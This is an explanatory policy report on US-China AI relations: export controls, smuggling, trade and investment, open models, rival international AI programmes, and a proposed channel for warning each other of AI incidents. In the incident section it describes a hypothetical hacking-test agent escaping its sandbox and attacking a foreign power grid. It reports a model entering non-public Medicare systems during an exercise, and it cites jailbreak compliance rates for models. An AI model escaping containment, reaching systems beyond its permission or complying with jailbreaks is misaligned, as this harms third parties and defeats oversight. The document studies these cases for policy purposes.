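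On 16 October 2026 China published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including ones for models, agents and computing clusters. The Singapore news site AsiaOne reported that the draft would cover deploying a restricted model abroad but not giving foreigners access through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for new open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one purpose of the controls was to prevent misuse.

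The exemptions make sense for a country whose companies win foreign users by giving models away. The draft still has some immediate effect, because exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list applies, according to the ChinaTalk newsletter's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The draft would also give Beijing the legal means to withhold a future model it considered too valuable or dangerous to share.

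### How much the controls have slowed China

The clearest evidence that export controls are having an effect is in Chinese chip production. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) compare the number and performance of the chips each company makes, and estimate that Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much total compute as Huawei. They think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030. It plans to improve its chips and connect more of them together, but the controls limit its best ways of expanding production.

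There is a similar gap between large Chinese and American data centres. Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) use satellite images and public documents to estimate that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest site, in the United States. They expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028. Chips are probably the main constraint, since China has plenty of electricity.

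Huawei's chips are nonetheless good enough for much everyday work. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. Serving customers is easier than training a new frontier model because each request needs only a small group of chips, and every request that runs on Huawei hardware frees an Nvidia chip for other work.

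Smuggling may have weakened the controls a good deal. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. If the two figures measure power in the same way, the smuggled chips would need about five sites the size of Horinger, which has at most 286 megawatts for AI.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) sets out part of SemiAnalysis's evidence, identifying at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026 from public trade data alone. China's reported server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's reported server exports to China. Taiwan records where it first ships a server, while China records where the server was made, so the gap should include servers that passed through a third country. The figures also include ordinary servers, which are legal to export. But the servers coming through Indonesia and Malaysia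 average $350,000 to $450,000 each, a plausible price for a machine full of AI chips and far too high for an ordinary one.

This is good evidence of large-scale smuggling but weaker evidence of the exact amount. The 1.5-gigawatt estimate rests partly on private sources, and SemiAnalysis sells the underlying data. The controls can still have an effect despite smuggling, because buyers who go through intermediaries generally pay more and get less support, and they can't easily plan a large data centre around deliveries that may never arrive.

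Export controls have set back Chinese models much less than Chinese hardware. If AI compute grows threefold a year, as it roughly has in recent years, a 25-fold gap in chip production corresponds to about three years. But even Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, a fairly gloomy assessment of China's prospects, suggests that Chinese models lag by at most nine months. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, China had earlier stayed close by smuggling American chips, renting them, and training its models on the answers of American ones. Washington and American AI companies acted against all three practices in November 2026. Chinese researchers have also become very good at getting more out of limited hardware, which no export control can prevent.

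If those sources have mattered so much, Chinese models should fall further behind during 2027. If the gap does not widen, the case for controlling hardware will look considerably weaker.

### Buying time or speeding up substitution

The American government has never expected the controls to stop China permanently. Rhodium Group's *All In* described the 2023 rules as a bet that time and innovation were on America's side while China and others tried to replace American technology. Supporters see even a one-year lead as potentially valuable because it could let the United States adopt the most capable systems first or give it more time to make them safe. Restrictions also give Washington something to offer in negotiations, as in the November 2025 truce.

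Critics think the controls create the competitor they are meant to hold back. Chinese companies preferred Nvidia's chips and software while they could get them. Once they couldn't rely on the supply, they had a strong reason to buy from Huawei and help improve its products. American companies also lose revenue that they could spend on research. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that its share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. The latest rule has also hurt cloud companies. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the research firm has tracked $12.58 billion of cloud business that operators or customers delayed or cancelled after the rule.

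How quickly China replaces imported chips with its own depends a good deal on the controls on chipmaking tools. A ban on chip sales raises demand for Chinese chips, but Huawei can benefit fully only if it can make enough of them, and the tool controls make this difficult. Chip controls without tool controls would therefore probably speed up substitution, while the two together can slow it for some years. The tool controls still have gaps. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor, made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, that was more advanced than the controls were supposed to allow.

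Selling China more chips, as critics of the controls propose, would give it more compute but would not necessarily keep it dependent on foreign suppliers. China wanted to be self-sufficient in chips well before 2022, and it has discouraged purchases even when Washington permitted them. The evidence so far favours the view that the controls buy time, at least in hardware, but it covers only four years. Critics also argue that the controls push China to replace foreign chips with its own, and the strongest version of that argument is about what China will be able to make in ten years.

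### CoCom and the embargo on the Soviet bloc

The closest precedent is the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, through which Western countries restricted trade with the Soviet bloc from 1950 to 1994. Its members were Japan and most NATO countries, and Australia joined near the end. It had a small office in Paris but no treaty, and each government enforced the rules through its own law.

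CoCom kept lists of weapons, nuclear items and dual-use industrial goods. Members reviewed the lists periodically and could change them only by unanimous agreement. If a company wanted to sell a listed item to the East, its government could ask the other members for an exception, which any of them could veto. The United States could therefore block an ally's sale, but allies could also keep items off the lists. They often did so, because Western Europe traded much more with the East than America did.

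The unanimity rule did not stop members from acting on their own when their interests diverged too far. During the Korean War, they adopted stricter controls on China than on the Soviet Union. Britain wanted more trade with China and abandoned the extra restrictions in 1957, and most other members soon did the same.

In CoCom's most famous failure, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union large computer-controlled milling machines that could shape very smooth submarine propellers. The sales took place between 1982 and 1984, and the Norwegian arms manufacturer Kongsberg supplied the electronic controls. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese authorities it was selling a simpler type of machine that didn't need CoCom's approval. An employee of a trading company involved in the deal informed CoCom in 1985, but the case became public only in 1987, when the machines had been running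 for several years.

American officials said the sale had helped make Soviet submarines quieter and so harder to find. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio outside the Capitol, and in 1988 Congress imposed sanctions on both companies. Japan and Norway tightened their laws. The military damage is less certain than the outrage suggested, since Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived. As in the Megaspeed case, detection was slow. The case also shows how much damage a single company can do when few others make the same machine.

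Scholars disagree about how much CoCom weakened the Soviet Union. The Swedish economist Gunnar Adler-Karlsson concluded in *Western Economic Warfare* (1968) that the embargo had done little to slow Soviet growth or military power. Soviet computing later fell years behind, but central planning was probably at least as important a cause as the embargo. Soviet spies and front companies also obtained a lot of Western technology despite the controls.

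There is more agreement about what kept CoCom's members together. In *Economic Containment* (1992), the political scientist Michael Mastanduno argued that CoCom worked best when it stuck to goods of clear military value and when the United States followed the rules it wanted others to follow. Allies resisted when Washington tried to damage the Soviet economy as a whole, and discipline weakened in the 1970s as the United States sought many exceptions for its own companies. By this reasoning, the H200 decision may have weakened allied cooperation, apart from any effect on China, because it is harder to ask a Dutch or Japanese company to give up sales while Nvidia makes them.

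### Allies in today's controls

Allies that cooperate to embargo a rival face a prisoner's dilemma among themselves. Each is safer if all of them refuse to sell, but each would earn the most by selling while the others refuse. A Republic of Agora (2024) report on chipmaking tools describes how foreign toolmakers won new Chinese business when the United States restricted its own companies first. It recommends fewer unilateral controls and more incentives for allies to join common ones.

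The United States has coordinated chip controls by negotiating with the few countries that matter, since CoCom has no successor that does this. The Wassenaar Arrangement works by consensus and includes Russia, so it is little use against China. The Netherlands and Japan introduced their own restrictions on chipmaking tools in 2023, and BIS's December 2024 rules rewarded countries with matching controls by exempting them from parts of the foreign direct product rule. This approach is quicker than persuading seventeen governments, as CoCom eventually had to, but it gives allies less say in the result.

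Export controls blur the line between cooperation and pressure. One bill in the Senate would compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers. The new licence requirements for Southeast Asia go further, since they apply to countries that never agreed to any embargo and trade heavily with both the United States and China. Malaysia and Singapore can help Washington find smuggled chips by checking shipments and inspecting data centres, but they have less reason to do so if they lose both the chips and their Chinese customers as a result.

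## Trade, open models and sharing the benefits of AI

Most trade between the United States and China has nothing to do with AI chips, and both countries gain from it. Tariffs on toys and soybeans are fairly easy to negotiate. Investment, researchers, data and AI models are harder, because they can enrich both countries but also strengthen a rival's armed forces. The two governments are also competing to supply AI to the rest of the world, which gives smaller states a choice of partners.

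### Tariff cuts on ordinary goods

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two governments set up a Board of Trade to manage trade in "non-sensitive" goods. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that "we can argue forever about export controls" but that both sides must want to trade some minimum amount, according to NTD's *US Seeks Public Comment on New Trade Board With China*. The Star's *US to seek public comment on which Chinese goods qualify* (2026) describes this as a shift to managed trade, since Washington has largely stopped trying to reform China's state-led economy.

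In September the board approved two lists of goods for tariff cuts, each list worth about $30 billion a year. Deccan Chronicle's *US, China Agree To Tariff Cuts On $30 Billion Worth Of Goods* (2026) counts 1,619 products on the American list and 77 on the Chinese list. The American goods include farm products and medical devices, and the Chinese ones are mostly household goods, toys and other consumer products. Neither government has announced a rate or a date, as Prokerala's *US-China tariff plan covers $30 billion each way* (2026) points out, though some news reports treated the cuts as settled.

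Cheating on such a deal would be easy to notice. Importers would soon complain if a government failed to cut a tariff, and the other side could then restore its own tariffs. The matching totals also reduce the worry that one side will gain more than the other, although they don't guarantee equal benefits. In 2024, $30 billion was about a fifth of US goods exports to China but only 7% of Chinese goods exports to the United States.

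An earlier deal failed even though the violation was easy to see. In the Phase One agreement of January 2020, China promised to buy an additional $200 billion of American exports over two years. The economist Chad Bown found that it bought none of the additional amount. The pandemic was partly to blame, and the targets were probably unrealistic. But the agreement had a procedure for disputes, and in a Federal Register notice the US government criticized the Biden administration for failing to enforce it. A tariff cut should be easier to carry out than a purchasing target, because the government sets the tariff.

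The board may find it harder to agree on which goods are non-sensitive once it moves beyond consumer goods. The US-China Business Council (USCBC, 2026) wants lower tariffs on industrial components that American factories can't get at home in sufficient quantity or at competitive prices. But a government might also want to depend less on a rival for these components. Greer says in The Standard's *US trade with China probably needs to be smaller* that trade should shrink so that the two countries depend less on each other.

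AI services make up little of the trade between the United States and China. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, and China requires developers to register public chatbots and screen the chatbots' output. American and Chinese AI companies therefore compete for customers mainly in other countries.

### Investment, researchers and data

The Beijing summit also produced a Board of Investment, but national security rules still restrict most deals involving advanced AI. A committee of US agencies reviews foreign purchases of American companies. Since January 2025, a Treasury rule has banned Americans from investing in Chinese developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, about the scale of the leading models of 2023. The limit is ten times lower for models trained mainly on biological data. China already has plenty of capital, so the rule is meant chiefly to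 cut off the advice and contacts that American investors bring.

Researchers also carry knowledge across borders. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers who had papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Of those it ranked in the top fifth, 47% earned their first degree in China and 18% in the United States, but 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China. The United States was therefore gaining a great deal from Chinese education.

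The United States and China have both made it harder for researchers to move between the two countries. Since 2020 the United States has refused visas to many Chinese graduate students with links to institutions that help China's armed forces. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Each government fears that its experts will reveal secrets or stay abroad. Either country could reverse this without an agreement by admitting more researchers, and may gain at the other's expense if it does.

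Data rules have become stricter too. Since April 2025 the US Justice Department has barred or restricted deals that would give China access to large amounts of Americans' sensitive data. For human genomes, the threshold is 100 people. China requires a security review before a company sends abroad "important" data or the personal data of more than a million people. These rules matter less for chatbots, which learn largely from public text, than for medical AI, where researchers would benefit from combining patient records from several countries.

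### Sharing technology without an agreement

A company that publishes a model's weights shares its technology with every country at once, at almost no cost per copy, and can't take it back. Users can train the model further on their own data, but they usually don't get the original training data or a full account of how the company made the model.

Open models, whose weights are free to download, are valuable to poorer countries. A health ministry could adapt one to a local language and keep patient records on its own servers, without paying an American company for each answer. But free weights remove only part of the cost, because the ministry would still need chips, electricity and engineers. Small models run on a laptop, but the most capable ones need a server full of expensive chips.

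China's leaders see open models as a way to gain influence. In CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), the economist Alicia García Herrero argues that Beijing wants to make them the global default and undercut American companies on price. She thinks that in much of the world, cost and access matter more than a slight advantage on benchmarks. But a developer can't charge much for a model that anyone can run, and competition has left Chinese AI companies with very little profit. They could decide to keep their best models private, and other countries have no agreement that would prevent this.

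Open-weight models also benefit rival countries. In 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at a military academy, had adapted an early version of Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, to help with military intelligence. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce the ban. The benefits now go largely to Americans, who can build on Chinese open-weight models.

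Governments disagree about whether the benefits of open models justify the risks. In July 2024 a US Commerce Department agency found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended monitoring them instead. A year later, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan encouraged American companies to release open models, partly to compete with China. Models have become far more capable since the 2024 assessment, so it is a weak guide to the dangers of releasing one today.

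American officials also warn about the safety of Chinese models. The US government's testing centre reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. The centre may be biased, since the US government wants American models to win, but the gap is large. Safeguards on open-weight models from any country are weak, because users can often train them away.

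### Rival offers to other countries

The United States wants other countries to buy complete packages of American AI, with chips, data centres, models and applications. In July 2025 Trump ordered a programme to export these packages, and companies apply to it in groups. The Commerce Department had received 78 applications by July 2026, three times its internal estimate, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that the department chose 33 groups in November and promised them priority in export reviews. Bidding for specific foreign deals was due to open on 30 November.

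Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the US programme could end up approving deals that companies would have pursued anyway. They want the government to use it as a tool of economic statecraft, which would presumably mean focusing on countries where American support could change the outcome.

China's main offer is membership of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records eight more signatures at the end of July, including those of Iran and Vietnam. By 9 November the total was 38, according to a foreign ministry statement in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. China became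 the first country to ratify the agreement when its legislature approved it on 6 November. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications.

Magliveras (2026), an international lawyer, explains that the organisation will cover only civilian AI and that a council of all members will try to decide by consensus. If that fails, the council will decide by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. Two-thirds of the members make a quorum. If all 38 signatories join, 26 could hold a meeting and 18 of them could pass a decision, assuming nobody abstained. With only the minimum of three members, China and one other member could pass any decision.

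Members will pay annual contributions on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail. WAICO can also take money from companies, other governments and individuals if the council approves, so it is unclear how much of the budget China will pay. A Lawfare analysis of the budgets of 20 international organisations recommends that an AI organisation be able to carry out its core work even if every voluntary contribution stopped. WAICO may struggle to do this if it relies heavily on voluntary contributions from China, its host.

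It is also unclear how much WAICO will add to what China already does. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, a Slovak think tank, describes it as mostly a container for projects China was already running with individual countries. China has promised training, regional cooperation centres and an AI system for weather warnings. But Michael Caster of the human rights group ARTICLE 19 warns that training officials and setting standards can gradually make China's state-centred approach look normal.

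The United States, the European Union and India have stayed out of WAICO. According to Ludovika, a Hungarian university's website, the United States did so because it is hostile to AI regulation, and the EU because it has its own, quite different rules. Other countries deal with both sides. Brazil and Indonesia are founding members of WAICO and are among the five countries for which Washington introduced new chip licences in November. American officials are therefore making chips harder to buy in some of the markets where they are promoting AI exports.

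The European Union is trying to depend less on both powers. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each, and its plans have since grown. Public money is meant to attract private investors, who would pay most of the cost. The chips would still come mostly from American designers, so the plan gives Europe more control over who uses compute than over who supplies it.

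The UN's two AI bodies have the widest membership but the least hardware to offer. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the scientific panel's 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity, by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to every member state. The same month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres also called for a $3 billion fund to help poorer countries gain skills, data and affordable compute.

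| Programme | Members | Who decides | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export programme | 33 groups of companies | US Commerce Department | Companies and buyers, sometimes with US government finance |
| WAICO | 38 signatories | Council: consensus, then two-thirds | Members' contributions and donations |
| EU gigafactories | Host states and companies | EU and host governments | Mostly private investors, with public support |
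| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | General Assembly appoints them | UN and voluntary contributions |
| UN Global Dialogue | 193 states | States discuss, without binding votes | UN and voluntary contributions |

### Atoms for Peace

A supplier could offer AI on condition that the buyer accepts safeguards. The United States tried this with nuclear technology after President Dwight Eisenhower gave his "Atoms for Peace" speech at the UN in December 1953. It provided research reactors, fuel and training to dozens of countries, which promised to use them peacefully and generally agreed to checks. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, later took over many of the inspections. American officials also hoped to win allies and customers before the Soviet Union did.

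India shows how such a bargain can fail. In 1956 Canada agreed to supply it with a research reactor, and the United States provided the heavy water to run the reactor. India promised to use both peacefully, but the agreements did not provide for inspections. Running the reactor turned some of its uranium fuel into plutonium, which India separated in its own plant and used in a nuclear test in 1974. India called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and denied breaking its promise. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main suppliers formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on stricter conditions.

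Scholars disagree about how typical India was. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries given civil nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats. Nicholas Miller, in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), argued that nuclear power makes a country better able to build weapons but also makes a secret effort easier to detect and sanctions more damaging. The findings are partly compatible, because Miller studied power programmes while Fuhrmann counted many kinds of assistance. Together they suggest that suppliers should require inspections from the start and be ready to cut off a customer that cheats.

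An AI supplier could do the second of these more easily than Canada could. Canada could not take its reactor back, but a supplier whose customers use its model over the internet can stop serving them within minutes. Buyers know this, and may prefer a supplier that can't cut them off. Blablová argues that rapidly changing US rules on foreign access to American models make China look like the steadier partner.

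Free models also limit what a supplier can demand. Suppose the best American model is worth *a* to a country and the best open-weight model is worth *f*. The country will accept safeguards only if they cost it less than:

a − f

Suppose the supplier's model is worth 10 to a buyer (*a*) and a free open model is worth 8 (*f*). The supplier can then ask for safeguards that reduce the value of its offer by up to 2. If no open model existed, they could reduce it by up to 10. A 1950s government that disliked the American terms for a reactor could turn to only a few other suppliers, and none of them could copy a reactor for free. Offering access in return for safeguards would therefore work better for large amounts of compute, which remain scarce, than for models.

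### CERN, the Space Station and ITER

States could also build AI together and share the result. Proposals for a joint laboratory often cite CERN, the European particle physics centre near Geneva. Twelve states founded it in 1954, and it now has 25 members. Each has one vote and pays roughly in proportion to its national income. CERN's convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results. Soviet physicists worked with CERN during the Cold War, because neither side could do much harm with knowledge about particles. CERN ended its cooperation agreement with Russia only in 2024, over the invasion of Ukraine.

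The International Space Station involved more sensitive technology. The United States brought Russia into the project in 1993, partly to keep Russian rocket engineers employed at home. Russia agreed in the same period to restrict its exports of missile technology, and its place in the project was also a reward for doing so. The station relies on engines in the Russian part to stay in orbit and on the American part for most of its electricity, so neither government could easily run it alone. This helps explain why they kept cooperating after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. China was never a partner. A 2011 US law bars NASA from most direct cooperation with China, which has since built its own station.

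ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, has both China and the United States as partners, along with the European Union, India, Japan, Russia and South Korea. The EU pays about 45% of the construction cost and the other partners about 9% each. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* notes that votes are weighted in similar proportions, but many decisions need unanimity.

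The partners supply most of their share as components, so that each country's companies learn to make the technology. This has made the project harder to manage. For example, some sections of the reactor vessel arrived with edges that did not match closely enough to weld. In 2006 the partners expected the machine to start in about 2016, but in 2024 the organisation postponed the start of research to 2034. Fusion technology was new and difficult, so a single country might also have run late, though probably by less.

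These projects show that rivals can pool money and expertise for decades, but a shared laboratory for frontier models would face new problems. A state that leaves CERN can't take the accelerator with it, while the weights of a frontier model fit on a few hard drives. Each partner could copy them and, after a quarrel, use the model for hacking or weapons research. The partners wouldn't need each other to run the model, as they do to run the Space Station, unless they kept the weights on shared hardware that no single government could unlock.

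Pooling costs is also less useful when companies are already paying them. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent about $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, more than 200 times CERN's annual budget. They and a few other companies own the technology and employ most of the people who understand it. A joint laboratory that excluded these companies would start far behind, and if it took as long to organise as ITER did, it would miss many generations of models. If the companies took part, governments would have to agree on who owned the results and compensate the companies for giving up their lead.

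A joint laboratory would be more realistic for work that partners don't mind rivals copying, such as weather forecasting, disease research or tools for checking AI systems. It could publish its results, as CERN does, and the ease of copying them would become an advantage. Middle powers have a stronger reason to pool money for frontier models, since few of them could afford to train one alone. But they would still need chips from the countries they want to depend on less.

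## Warnings of AI incidents and crisis communication

Warnings of AI incidents are among the easiest things for rival states to agree on, because both sides would lose if one mistook the other's accident for an attack and retaliated. A government also gives up much less by sending a warning than by sharing a laboratory, since the message can be a few lines long and the sender keeps all its models and chips.

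Suppose an American company is testing how well an AI agent can hack. The agent escapes from its sandbox, reaches the internet and attacks the computers of a Chinese electricity company. Engineers there can see that the attack comes from American servers, but not whether anyone ordered it. If Beijing decides that the US government did, it may retaliate against American power companies. A quick message from Washington could explain the accident and help the engineers block the agent. An agent being tested in China could also escape and attack American companies.

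Milder accidents have already crossed borders. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI reported no evidence that individual records had been accessed. But the Australian government did not hear of the breach until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

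A warning reveals to a rival that a company has an agent capable of escaping, and perhaps which flaw let it out. The rival's reply may show how well it monitors its own networks. But a government has more control over what it writes in a warning than over what inspectors notice. Cheating also matters less than in arms control, because if a government hides an accident, its rival is mostly no worse off than it would have been without an agreement.

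### The September 2026 agreement

ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' nearly identical published accounts of what Trump and Xi agreed in Washington. Both accounts include a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House uses its preferred term, "Super Intelligence" (SI), while the Chinese State Council uses "AI". The next exchange is due "by November 2026" according to the American text and in November according to the Chinese one.

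The difference in names could matter when officials decide what to report. An American official might take "SI incidents" to mean only those involving the most advanced models, while "AI incidents" could include a crash between driverless lorries. The two sides may well mean the same thing, but neither passage defines an incident.

Treasury Secretary Bessent had focused on the channel in talks with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). On 10 November he said he expected the dialogue to cover model testing and ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command" (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). EconoTimes points out that China's public summary did not list these topics. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant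 to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump said they had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Bessent announced the understanding on human involvement in military decisions.

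Neither government appears to have announced a session of the AI dialogue in November, so there is no public result to assess, though officials may have discussed AI in private. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry did announce the first meeting of the new Board of Trade, held on 13 November. Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, which suggests that the governments counted their September talks as the first. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) covered those talks just before the Washington summit.

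### What the channel needs in order to work

To handle the escaped agent, the two governments would need a definition of an incident, a threshold for reporting it, named offices, a way to authenticate messages, and a rule for how the recipient responds. Neither has published any of these. Bessent has said only that the incidents would be serious.

The most detailed proposal is *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Elmgren and Koh, two researchers at the American think tank IAPS. It defines an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. This excludes slow problems, such as a model that gradually becomes less accurate. Elmgren and Koh also propose handling clearly hostile acts by a state through other channels.

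The escaped agent shows two difficulties with this definition. First, a warning would help most in the early hours, when the agent may have entered the electricity company's network but not yet endangered anyone. Second, Chinese officials would not initially know whether they were dealing with a hostile state, so the channel has to be open to incidents that might turn out to be attacks. A lower threshold could require a warning whenever a developer loses control of an agent that has reached foreign computers, but too low a threshold would make serious warnings hard to pick out among trivial ones.

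Elmgren and Koh suggest the US State Department could run the American end of the channel, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing centre. China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's main AI regulator. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian offices because political disputes tend to disrupt military contacts more. Permanent offices would also help the channel survive elections. The State Department post that helped lead the Geneva talks did not outlast the change of US administration, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

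Authentication matters because a criminal, or conceivably the AI agent itself, could forge a warning or an all-clear. The Moscow-Washington hotline of 1963 guarded against forgery with secret keys on paper tape. Each government made the keys for its own messages and delivered matching tapes through its embassy. The encryption machines were a commercial Norwegian model, so neither side had to reveal its own ciphers. The United States and China could do much the same today with published cryptography and keys that diplomats exchange in person.

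The hardest rule to write is what a state must do when it receives a warning of an AI incident. Beijing, for example, could promise to acknowledge the warning and pass it to whoever decides on retaliation. It would be much less willing to promise to delay retaliation for a day, because an attacker could exploit the delay by sending a false warning. A 1971 Soviet-American agreement on nuclear accidents was more modest. It required each side to report an accident that might lead to war and allowed either to ask the other about unexplained events.

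### When a warning is believable

A secure line can prove who sent a message, but not that the message is true. A government that had ordered an attack could use the line to claim it was an accident.

Suppose Chinese officials initially think there is a 50% chance that the attack is deliberate. They expect a warning after 90% of real accidents, and a false warning with 30% of deliberate attacks. If a warning arrives, the chance of a deliberate attack falls to:

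(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 25%

The same method gives the other results in this table of invented numbers:

| Accidents followed by a warning | Attacks with a false warning | Chance of attack after a warning | Chance of attack after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 25% | 88% |
| 50% | 30% | 38% | 58% |
| 90% | 10% | 10% | 90% |

If a warning channel leads Chinese officials to expect Washington to report nearly every AI accident, they will probably take silence as a sign of guilt, even when American officials haven't heard about the accident. Both governments therefore need companies to report accidents to them quickly, and each needs a realistic idea of how much the other knows. Elmgren and Koh acknowledge that domestic reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but think fixing this before setting up the channel would take too long.

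The last row shows the value of making false warnings rarer. One way is to include details in the warning that would ruin a deliberate attack, such as the addresses the agent is using and how to block it. An attacker could still disclose some details and withhold others, so the details would reassure the receiver most if they stopped the agent.

### Moscow, the high seas and Chernobyl

Lawfare recounts that during the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet diplomats in Washington relied on a telegraph company's messenger to collect their cables. The hotline that followed was a teleprinter link rather than a telephone. Leaders wrote in their own languages, which gave both sides time to translate and think. Operators tested the line every hour. The agreement required each government to deliver messages promptly to its leader, but did not require a reply.

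The two governments used the line dozens of times, according to *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026). One message from the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967 closely resembles an AI warning. Israeli forces had mistakenly attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, and the United States was sending aircraft towards it. President Johnson told Moscow that the aircraft were only going to investigate, so that Soviet commanders would not take the flight for an American intervention. The line was less useful when the sides disagreed about intentions. In 1979 the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev used it to tell President Carter that Afghanistan had invited Soviet troops in, but Carter did not believe him.

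The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with collisions and dangerous manoeuvres between the US and Soviet navies. It banned simulated attacks on the other side's ships, set out signals for ships operating close together and required the navies to review incidents every year. It did not limit the number of ships or where they could sail. In *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985), the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones credited it with making serious incidents less common. The agreement could not settle political disputes, and in 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in waters the Soviet Union claimed.

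The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident is the most demanding of the precedents. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until 28 April, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Governments adopted the convention that September, and China, the United States and the Soviet Union all joined.

The convention specifies most of what the AI channel leaves undefined. A state must report an accident if radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border in amounts that could affect another country's safety. It must immediately give the time, place and nature of the accident, and each member must name a contact point. States may report accidents with nuclear weapons but do not have to.

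A legal duty to report accidents does not guarantee an honest report. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, and later research pointed to a Russian nuclear site in the Urals. Russia denied that an accident had happened there. The amounts reaching other countries were small, so the duty to report may not have applied.

Hiding a radioactive leak is fairly pointless because foreign instruments can detect it. Foreign engineers may also detect an escaped AI agent. But while nobody would mistake the fallout from Chernobyl for a Soviet attack on Sweden, an agent's accidental intrusion may look exactly like espionage or sabotage. An early explanation is therefore more valuable after an AI incident than after a nuclear one, but also harder to trust.

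### Calls that Beijing did not answer

The United States and China already have several crisis lines. They agreed on a link between their presidents in 1998, one between their defence ministries in 2008 and one for cybercrime in 2016. According to Elmgren and Koh, the defence line needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call, which is far too slow for responding to an AI agent spreading through computer networks.

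Freeman and McFarland describe how Chinese officials responded to American messages in six tense episodes:

| Year | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade by mistake | President Jiang Zemin refused President Clinton's call for several days |
| 2001 | An American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided | The foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the US ambassador |
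| 2016 | A Chinese vessel seized an American underwater drone | The crew acknowledged radio messages, then ignored them |
| 2020 | China feared an American attack before the US election | The top US general got through and reassured his counterpart |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, the US House speaker, visited Taiwan | The two top American defence officials could not reach their counterparts |
| 2023 | The United States shot down a Chinese balloon | The defence minister refused a call on the defence line |

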